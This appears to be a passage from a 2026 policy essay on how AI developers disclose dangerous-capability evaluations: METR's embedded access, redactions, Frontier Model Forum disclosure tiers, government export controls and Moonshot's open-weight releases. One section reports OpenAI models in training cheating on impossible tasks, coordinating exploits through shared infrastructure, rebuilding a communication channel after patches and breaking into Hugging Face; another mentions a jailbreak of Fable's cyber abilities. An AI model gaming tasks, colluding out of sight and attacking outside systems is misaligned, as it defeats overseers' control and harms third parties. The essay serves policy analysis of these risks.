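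In October Anthropic replaced its veto with a new arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. The report adds that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models, and that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

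This fixes much of the problem with short visits and restricted publication, but it ties the evaluators more closely to Anthropic. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices and on its computers depends on it operationally to some degree.

Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was not a meaningful check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

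METR's criticism of two Risk Reports is evidence that these ties have not kept it quiet, though outsiders cannot know whether METR would have been harsher without them. The point about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic can carry on as before even if METR publishes a disagreement. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away.

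Funding creates a similar difficulty. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, on the condition that payment never depends on the results. Evaluators that refuse such payments usually need donations, and a proposal published in Tech Policy Press described philanthropic support as too unpredictable and too small for a growing field. Under the proposal, developers would pay into a common fund that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. Evaluators would then depend on the industry for money rather than on the company they were assessing. Brundage and colleagues also propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer.

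### What outsiders have not reviewed

METR lacked the expertise to review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it left them out. Its published reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research, two of the four threat models that the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts. Outside review of the biological sections would have been useful, given the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, had the authority to commission an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged the Trust to commission one next time.

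Reviews of other developers are rarer still. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of harm that AI agents might cause inside the companies that build them. A few months earlier, METR had counted twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks. The four participants could decide which of their private evidence METR disclosed. But they had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, which is reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The study did not assess whether outsiders could use the companies' models to build weapons or attack computer systems.

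More reviewers would not be enough if developers give them little to review. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of verification is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. METR could dispute Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had set out an argument that depended on it. SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5 as "sub-threshold" without giving a threshold, which leaves a reviewer much less to dispute.

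## What is withheld from the public, and can a trusted reader stand in for it?

Developers give three main reasons for withholding some evidence from the public: it could help an attacker, test questions could end up in the training data of later models, and competitors could use it. Each reason justifies withholding certain details, but developers also leave out details that none of these reasons covers.

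### Information that could help an attacker

OpenAI withheld the specific ideas that two pandemic experts got from GPT-6.2 Astra, citing information hazards, meaning harms that could follow from publishing true information. A workable attack plan is dangerous wherever it comes from, and publishing it in a system card would put it in front of people who might never have thought to ask a model for one.

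The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* describes a related risk, attention hazards. A report may alert people to ways of misusing AI in biology even if it contains no instructions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 as an industry body.

A detail is hazardous if reading it would let an attacker do something they couldn't do before. The name of a pathogen in a test question, a laboratory procedure or the wording of a successful jailbreak might help them. The number of questions, the margin of error and the time human experts had for the test would not, and much of what the 2025 reports left out was of this harmless kind.

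Attention hazards are harder to limit because almost any frank result could draw an attacker's interest. An attacker can learn which product to try from a card reporting that a model beats virologists at laboratory troubleshooting. But developers already publish such scores, so leaving out the human baseline hides very little from attackers while depriving other readers of a good deal of information.

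The concern is stronger when a particular model is both knowledgeable and badly protected. The Forum's advice is not quite consistent about released models with unfixed weaknesses. It favours naming a model that is already publicly available, since outside security experts could then help to fix the problem, but it advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

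Some hazards also last longer than others. A jailbreak loses most of its value to attackers once the developer has blocked it, but a method for making a virus more dangerous stays hazardous. The Forum suggests that evaluators could share a vulnerability more widely after it is fixed, or after a set period such as 12 months. The hazard from such a vulnerability justifies delaying publication more than it justifies withholding the details permanently.

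### Test questions that leak into training data

Publishing a test's questions and answers risks contamination, which OpenAI's staff worried about with ExploitBench. On a dangerous-capability test, memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, but the test can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, and replacing it takes experts' time.

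This reason justifies withholding little beyond the questions and the answer key. It doesn't justify withholding the number of questions, who wrote them or how people scored, and it doesn't rule out publishing a sample question. Memorising one answer would add at most three percentage points to a model's score on Anthropic's 33-question bioweapons test, and the company could stop counting that question.

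Once models have saturated a private test, high scores on it are no longer very informative, so its developer loses little by publishing the harmless questions. Outside reviewers can also read a secret test without contaminating it, provided they keep it off the internet. Contamination is therefore a good reason to limit who sees the questions, but not to withhold them from everyone outside the company.

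### Trade secrets

Anthropic's October announcement on independent evaluators gives computing power and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Elicitation methods can also be commercially sensitive, but human baselines and margins of error are not.

Automated AI research is difficult to evaluate without seeing confidential information, because the company's most valuable secrets are also the best evidence about the risk. A reviewer can judge a virology test without knowing how the company trained its model, but to judge whether AI is speeding up the company's research, the reviewer has to know what the company discovered, how much the discovery improved its models, and whether people or AI made it.

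Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which was a large step up from its earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that step, quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, and had interviewed them to confirm that they had little help from AI. It considered this its most direct evidence, but described it as "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal the research.

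Anthropic also argues that publishing some secrets could speed up other developers. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe has a reason to accept this argument, even if they don't care about Anthropic's profits. But withholding the same information would also protect the company's lead, and an outsider can't tell from a redacted paragraph whether it was withheld for safety or for commercial advantage.

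Secrecy can also slow the spread of safety methods. Cotra writes that companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. She often talks to researchers at AI companies who study competitors' system cards and risk reports to see how those companies handle monitoring or alignment training. The documents would be more useful with more detail than they usually have.

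In many cases a developer can protect the sensitive part and still publish something useful.

| Detail | Best reason to withhold it | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Private test questions and answers | Help to attackers; leakage into training data | The number of questions, their topics and one edited example |
| Prompts and tools used for elicitation | Help to attackers; trade secrets | The number of attempts, hours of work and general approach |
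| A working jailbreak | Help to attackers, until the developer fixes it | The success rate now, and the method later |
| Research advances and computing power | Trade secrets | A rough range, or the findings of a reviewer who saw the figures |
| Human scores, margins of error, whether safeguards were on | None of the three | The details themselves |
| The results that would have changed the verdict | Usually none of the three | The details themselves |

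### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information from biological evaluations by who should see it. Under its scheme, evaluators should share information more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so won't create a hazard.

| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, the type of test, an example task, the main scores, human baselines and the study's limitations |
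| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods of sensitive tests, detailed interpretation of the results, ways of enhancing the model |
| Private | The developer, and others who need the information to act, such as a national security agency | A specific way to exploit a specific model, biology-related training data, private question sets |

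The Forum's tiers draw on discussions with experts and reflect the preliminary thinking of its member companies, so developers helped write the guidance on what they should disclose. Even so, the Forum recommends more disclosure in some areas than developers were providing in spring 2025. It says reports on benchmarks should include one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed, but none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded did so. It also says human baselines should be public, but Google had left them out for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

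Many of the experts wanted developers to disclose elicitation publicly, but too few agreed, so the Forum assigned it to trusted networks. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that a public report could give the hours spent enhancing the model, or general principles such as whether the model had tools.

Restricting the detailed interpretation of results is more questionable. The public would get the scores and the overall risk level, but only trusted networks would get the explanation of what those scores imply about real harm. Readers of o3's card lacked this explanation when OpenAI rated the model below High despite its expert-level scores. Some interpretations contain hazardous details, such as which step of an attack a model makes easier. But a sentence stating which scores would have led to a higher rating normally reveals nothing hazardous, and McCaslin and colleagues want it in the public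 report.

The right tier can also depend on the result. The Forum says eight of its 18 kinds of information could change tier, including example tasks and the names of the models. If a model crosses a capability threshold, evaluators may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general facts such as the risk level. When a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, some experts want more openness about everything, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to be able to examine the claim.

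This distinction makes sense for hazards, but it gives the public the least information about the most capable models. It works for Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is not capable enough to reach the CB-2 threshold. OpenAI, however, already rates its main models High in biology and argues that its safeguards make them safe to release. For these models, the public mostly needs to know how well the safeguards work, but the Forum would keep a detailed list of the safeguards' weaknesses private.

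### Letting someone else read it

STREAM allows developers to address this through attestation, in which an independent party vouches for the withheld details. Suppose a company has a secret test of 40 questions about a dangerous virus. It could publish a statement from a named biosecurity group that has read all 40 questions and considers 30 of them relevant to a real attack. Without seeing the questions, readers would learn that a quarter of them may be irrelevant, which they could not learn from a statement that "outside experts reviewed the test."

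METR did something similar for Anthropic when it reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. It saw confidential material, including a draft review by an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work, and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. METR (2026) also reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, assessing the redactions on four criteria, including their scope.

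An attestation can depend on things the reader can't see. For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm, in an "assurance checklist", some assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers. Readers therefore had to trust METR's account of the evidence, and METR had to trust some of what Anthropic told it.

The evaluator METR also attaches redaction statements to its reports, which tell readers whether a company removed anything and whether the removals affected the conclusions. In an online discussion, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what was omitted from the report on its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of another assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

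The statement on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, its pilot study of AI agents inside four companies, is almost as reassuring. It says that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR was unusually open about how much judgement this involved. It flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note to readers.

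METR also let companies leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but outsiders can't rule out that another company joined and left. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It said that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that this influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions.

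METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to believe it. But a redaction that is unimportant to those conclusions may still matter to someone with a different question. METR was assessing whether AI agents could start operating without human permission and resist being shut down. A legislator might care more about which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, a comparison METR deliberately avoided inviting.

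### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer arrangement in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In the passage Gyges quotes, he called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to do this without waiting for the other developers.

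He also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in private negotiations. The companies feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals.

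One of these people described two possible precautions. Employees could watch the embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Both would reduce leaks but weaken the review. Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and evaluators confined to one company can't easily tell how its practices compare with a competitor's. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, which makes it harder to limit each one to a single company at a time.

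The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator that works with several developers has confidential information about each of them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The rules also keep outsiders from knowing which developer METR is working with until METR or the developer announces it.

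Attackers have targeted METR too. In March 2026, someone stole a key that gave paid access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called them near-misses and increased its security spending.

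Reuters noted that the talks were changing quickly, and two days after its story, Anthropic announced terms for METR's team that replaced a veto over publication with a right to demand certain redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic hoped evaluators would come to understand its systems as well as it does.

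Besides METR, Anthropic was working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and was in early discussions with several other organisations. Accenture's involvement is a commercial arrangement, while METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An unpaid evaluator avoids the pressure a paid firm may feel to keep a client, but it can still lose the access it needs to do evaluations.

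Reuters also reported a problem that better contracts may not solve. Someone with knowledge of past dealings with the companies said that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. An assessment METR published in November was a clear example.

### METR's November assessment

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The work had begun on 12 August, before Amodei's essay, and lasted eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

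METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa attributes the conclusion to most of the METR staff who worked on the project, so it was apparently not unanimous.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or the company may tune its models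 to benchmarks less than others do.

METR then had to estimate how much of the extra speed came from AI rather than from other sources, such as more staff or computing power. It guessed a majority, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. If 80% is right, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 if the overall rate is 1.9, or to 2.6 if the overall rate is 3. Any conclusion about whether AI has doubled the pace of progress therefore depends on two uncertain estimates.

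A reader can follow this arithmetic but can't check much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

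Despite the redactions, METR published a finding that many people would find alarming, and Anthropic broadly agrees with it. This makes it less likely that the company used the redactions to make the results look better. But the redactions still prevent the public from judging whether 1.9 was a good estimate or whether a different group of experts would have settled on 1.4.

News coverage could not make up for this. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and its estimate ranges from a modest acceleration to a tripling.

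### Checking facts and weighing evidence

Cotra had described a better standard in September, writing in a personal capacity. She argued that other scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to read the evidence and judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. She thinks METR came close to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she believes a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

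The November assessment was much further from that standard. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. So even readers who fully trust METR's honesty have to rely on its judgement about which interpretation was most likely.

Delegated review works best when the hidden material contains a definite answer. A reviewer with access can find out whether all 16 employees answered a survey question, whether a filter was running, or whether the unpublished estimate was 1.97 when the public report said only "below two". Two competent reviewers with the same documents should agree on these facts, so the public has to trust only that the reviewer is honest and saw the right documents. But competent reviewers may well disagree about how much of a company's progress AI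 has caused, or how much risk is acceptable. On those questions, one reviewer's conclusion is weak evidence of what others would have concluded from the same material.

Public evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only verdicts, outsiders have trouble telling a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. Developers choose who reviews them, so a company wanting an easy review could hire the lenient one with little damage to its reputation. METR has earned some trust by publishing criticism that outsiders could follow, but a new evaluator whose reports were mostly redacted could not earn trust this way.

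Where publication really would be harmful, more than one trusted reader could see the evidence. If two groups separately reached the same conclusion, the public would depend less on the judgement of either, and if they disagreed, people would learn that the evidence was ambiguous. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, tested this possibility in late November by asking Anthropic for the unredacted report.

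Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, asking for a copy in confidence. He acknowledged the case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

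Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions applies less strongly to this request, because competitors would gain nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked. The risk of a leak grows with every reader, though. Members of parliament are not specialists in measuring AI progress, so the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, would be better able to judge the technical evidence on the committee's behalf. Byrne asked for the report by 11 December.

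## Which decisions do the reports inform?

Supporters of publication also argue that it helps people make decisions. A published result can do this only if it reaches someone who still has a decision to make and contains the information that person needs.

| Who decides | The decision | What they need, and when | What a public report usually gives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Whether to release a model, and with which safeguards | Full results before release | Nothing its staff don't already know |
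| Governments | Whether to restrict a model, pass a law or prepare for attacks | Results before release, compared with models already available | Scores at launch |
| Business customers | Which model to buy and what to connect it to | Reliability, security and how often safeguards block ordinary work, at purchase and after updates | Some of this, but nothing about the customer's own systems |
| Biosecurity and cybersecurity defenders | Which weak points to fix first | Which steps of an attack have become easier, as early as possible | A general warning without the sensitive details |
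| Other developers | How to test and protect their own models | Methods, while they are still designing their own | Enough to copy an idea, seldom enough to repeat a test |
| Forecasters | When to expect a dangerous ability | The same test on many models over time | Scores, often on tests that change |

### What testing did and what publishing added

In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The testing led to these protections, and publishing the results contributed only if Anthropic would have been less careful had it kept them secret.

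Publication let outsiders question Anthropic's decision to release a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without those protections. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the website AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not explained why its results justified this decision.

OpenAI had an even less clear result for ChatGPT agent that July. It activated the safeguards for the High threshold even though it wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the product had reached that level. These safeguards, too, would have worked just as well if OpenAI had kept the classification secret.

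DNA suppliers and health agencies learned from the announcement that a leading developer no longer relied on its product lacking dangerous capabilities. The announcement also made the decision harder to reverse quietly, because OpenAI would have to explain why a later, stronger model got a lower rating. Other developers made similar acknowledgements within months. They may have followed OpenAI's and Anthropic's example, but their models were also improving, so they might have had to make the same decision anyway.

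A planned report can influence a decision before it is published. An employee who wants a stronger safeguard can point out that outsiders will soon read the scores. These conversations happen inside companies, so it is hard to know how often the argument works.

### Reports that arrive after the decision

When a system card comes out on launch day, the developer has already decided to release the model. Readers can still use the card for later decisions, such as whether to buy the model or regulate the next one. If the developer hosts the model on its own servers, readers can also press for tighter safeguards.

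A report published at launch cannot help prevent harm that happens before launch. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing an internal evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives one timeline of the events. Weeks before the attack, models in training received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI discovered this activity after it caused an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

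Hugging Face would have benefited from a warning during those weeks, but no product launch was due to prompt a system card. Periodic risk reports are meant to close this gap, since they cover internal use and don't depend on a launch. A developer worried about a model therefore can't put off reporting its risks publicly just by delaying its release.

The reporting schedule still leaves long gaps. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered models up to 15 July. If the company had started using a new model internally the next day and taken the full six months that its policy allows before the next report, the public would have waited about seven months to read about it, unless the model went on sale sooner. That may be soon enough for a legislature drafting a law, but a company whose servers are about to come under attack needs to hear about an incident within hours or days.

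### Governments act mostly on private information

The best-documented case of a government responding to a public claim about dangerous capabilities began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the think tank CSIS, traces the order President Trump signed in June to this model. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, also dates the process from the April announcement.

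This shows that an alarming disclosure can move a government that was reluctant to regulate. It is weaker evidence that detailed reports have the same effect, because officials could have reacted to the headline without reading any test results. They were already working with Anthropic and OpenAI on voluntary national security testing. California's attorney general cited OpenAI's report on its own monitoring in his lawsuit, so he clearly read a developer's published findings, but by then the harm had occurred.

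The federal government's most forceful decision did not come from developers' evaluation reports. In June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, officials had become alarmed by a threat report in which Amazon claimed to have jailbroken Fable's cybersecurity capabilities. Amazon told reporters that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

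To decide well, officials needed to know what the jailbreak let an attacker do that they couldn't already do with other models. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, but Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. In Anthropic's own tests, older or weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and about half a dozen existing models wrote the same demonstration code.

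If Anthropic was right, the controls did little for security, and a comparison with existing models would have been the most useful evidence on the first day. A launch report could not have included that comparison, because the jailbreak had not yet been found. The government lifted the controls after weeks of negotiation. By then Anthropic had trained new filters, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had stress-tested them.

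The June executive order set up a more regular private channel between developers and the government. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), a developer can ask the government whether an upcoming model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with the officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Lawfare reports that, within days of the signing, OpenAI promised to take part.

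It is less certain whether a company could safely decline. The government initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, according to Fortune (2026), and it had just forced another model, Fable, off the market. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

Private access lets officials test the model itself while the developer can still change its plans. But outsiders don't learn which tests the officials ran or what result would make them object. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not published the framework, which left it unclear even which models the framework covered. State legislators and governments without their own arrangement still depend on what developers publish, as does anyone who wants to judge whether the administration was right to restrict a model or allow its release.

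### What customers and defenders can use

Dangerous-capability scores matter to a business mainly when it connects a model to its own network. An agent that is good at exploiting software could do damage there by mistake or because an attacker has tricked it. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, TechInformed pointed businesses to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises them to decide in advance who approves an agent's access, who monitors the agent and who can stop it. A high hacking score is a good reason to take this advice, but the right precautions depend on the network.

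Customers also need to know how much ordinary work the safeguards will block. Security professionals complained that Fable 5's filters stopped routine defensive tasks, and Anthropic expected the new filters to flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that government review could delay companies' access to new capabilities.

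No customer is known to have publicly chosen or rejected a model because of a published dangerous-capability result. Amazon, which had more at stake than most, ran its own tests. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier models require recurring evaluations, audit logs and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. A buyer with those terms in its contract would rely much less on the launch report.

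People who defend against biological attacks have to decide whether to spend money on screening DNA orders, watching for outbreaks or developing vaccines faster, and it helps to know which step of an attack AI has made easier. CSIS cites two studies that together help answer this. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have.) In the other, which had 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-step task in a real laboratory.

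These results support spending on physical barriers, such as screening DNA orders, because the models of that time seem to have made planning easier but not laboratory work. The US Department of Health and Human Services was due to update its screening framework in August 2025, two months after OpenAI publicly warned that its coming models would reach the High capability level in biology. CSIS found the update still unfinished a year later. The government had the warning, so a lack of information was probably not the main obstacle.

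Cybersecurity defenders need access to a model more than a report about it, because they can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A card published on launch day gives them no head start over attackers, who can read it and try the model the same day. The draft order would have given trusted agencies and operators of critical infrastructure up to 90 days of early access. The Foundation for American Innovation, which wants defenders to have faster access, called the 30-day version a step forward but questioned whether the government was doing enough.

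### Releases that nobody can undo

Some developers publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. They cannot recall the weights afterwards, so they need good evidence about the model's dangerous capabilities before publishing. A company that instead hosts its model can add filters later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

A mistake in testing is therefore serious. Stein-Perlman describes how Meta once ruled out dangerous hacking ability in a model after testing it with methods that were very poor at drawing out its abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

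Testers also have to consider what a model could do after people modify it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI imitated an attacker by training versions to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on this "malicious fine-tuning", reports that even these versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below High in biology.

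Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 gave outsiders some time to respond. The company offered the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so in an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

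The assessment came four days before the deadline, when Moonshot could still have changed its plans. The Decoder reported that Moonshot released the weights anyway, and the comparison with leading models gave it little reason not to. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack on a simulated network that had no active defenders. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

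Moonshot was more cautious with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October. Its staff had noticed that the model became steadily better at hacking as they scaled up the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), they traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. They removed both but kept the general coding tasks, then compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything.

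The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the program, and had three attempts to take control. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
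| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking data left in | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It also lowered the model's performance from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. That ranking matters because Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). An attacker who can already download a better hacking model gains less from a new one.

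The principle is weaker than it sounds. Moonshot measures the frontier partly by closed models, and says that K3.1 Pro remains behind some closed models that have been public for at least three months. Developers of closed models can tighten their filters and monitoring, while users can strip the protections from an open model. Maier points out that outsiders also cannot check the comparison, because Moonshot used an internal test. Neither of Moonshot's two scores measures how much ability an attacker could restore by retraining the released model on hacking data.

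Removing the hacking data would have made the model somewhat less useful to attackers even if Moonshot had not disclosed it. Publishing the two scores showed the size of the effect, and a statement about the removal would have sounded much more reassuring without them. Other developers can see from the scores that this kind of filtering has a limited effect. Network operators can see that a model anyone may download exploits most newly disclosed flaws in the test, so they have less time to install patches. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November, so operators could count on at most twelve days to prepare.

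### Competitors and forecasters

Under Moonshot's principle, its decision to release a model depends partly on what its rivals' models can do. Each time another company releases a better hacking model, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous one without breaking its rule. High scores in a competitor's system card could therefore help to justify a risky release. In this case Moonshot ran the comparison itself, so it would have reached the same answer without reading a competitor's card.

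Developers can also copy good practice. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same comparison of scores with and without the relevant training data. A large company would need some computing power to do this, and the two scores would help an attacker very little.

Forecasters need to know how soon anyone will be able to download abilities that only a few companies now offer. According to The Decoder, the UK institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A government could plan around such an estimate. If it had relied on general benchmarks instead, it would have overestimated K3's hacking ability, because K3 came close to the leading models on those benchmarks but was much further behind at hacking.

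The public assessment of K3 also quickly became outdated. Fourteen weeks after K3's launch, its successor solved 81% of the tasks in a test where K3 had solved a third. Forecasters can't run later models through that test themselves, because it is Moonshot's own. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench is public and therefore better for this purpose, but it has only 41 tasks. A model that fails all 41 could still succeed on up to 7% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence, and a small chance of success may be enough for an attacker with many targets.

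### "So what?"

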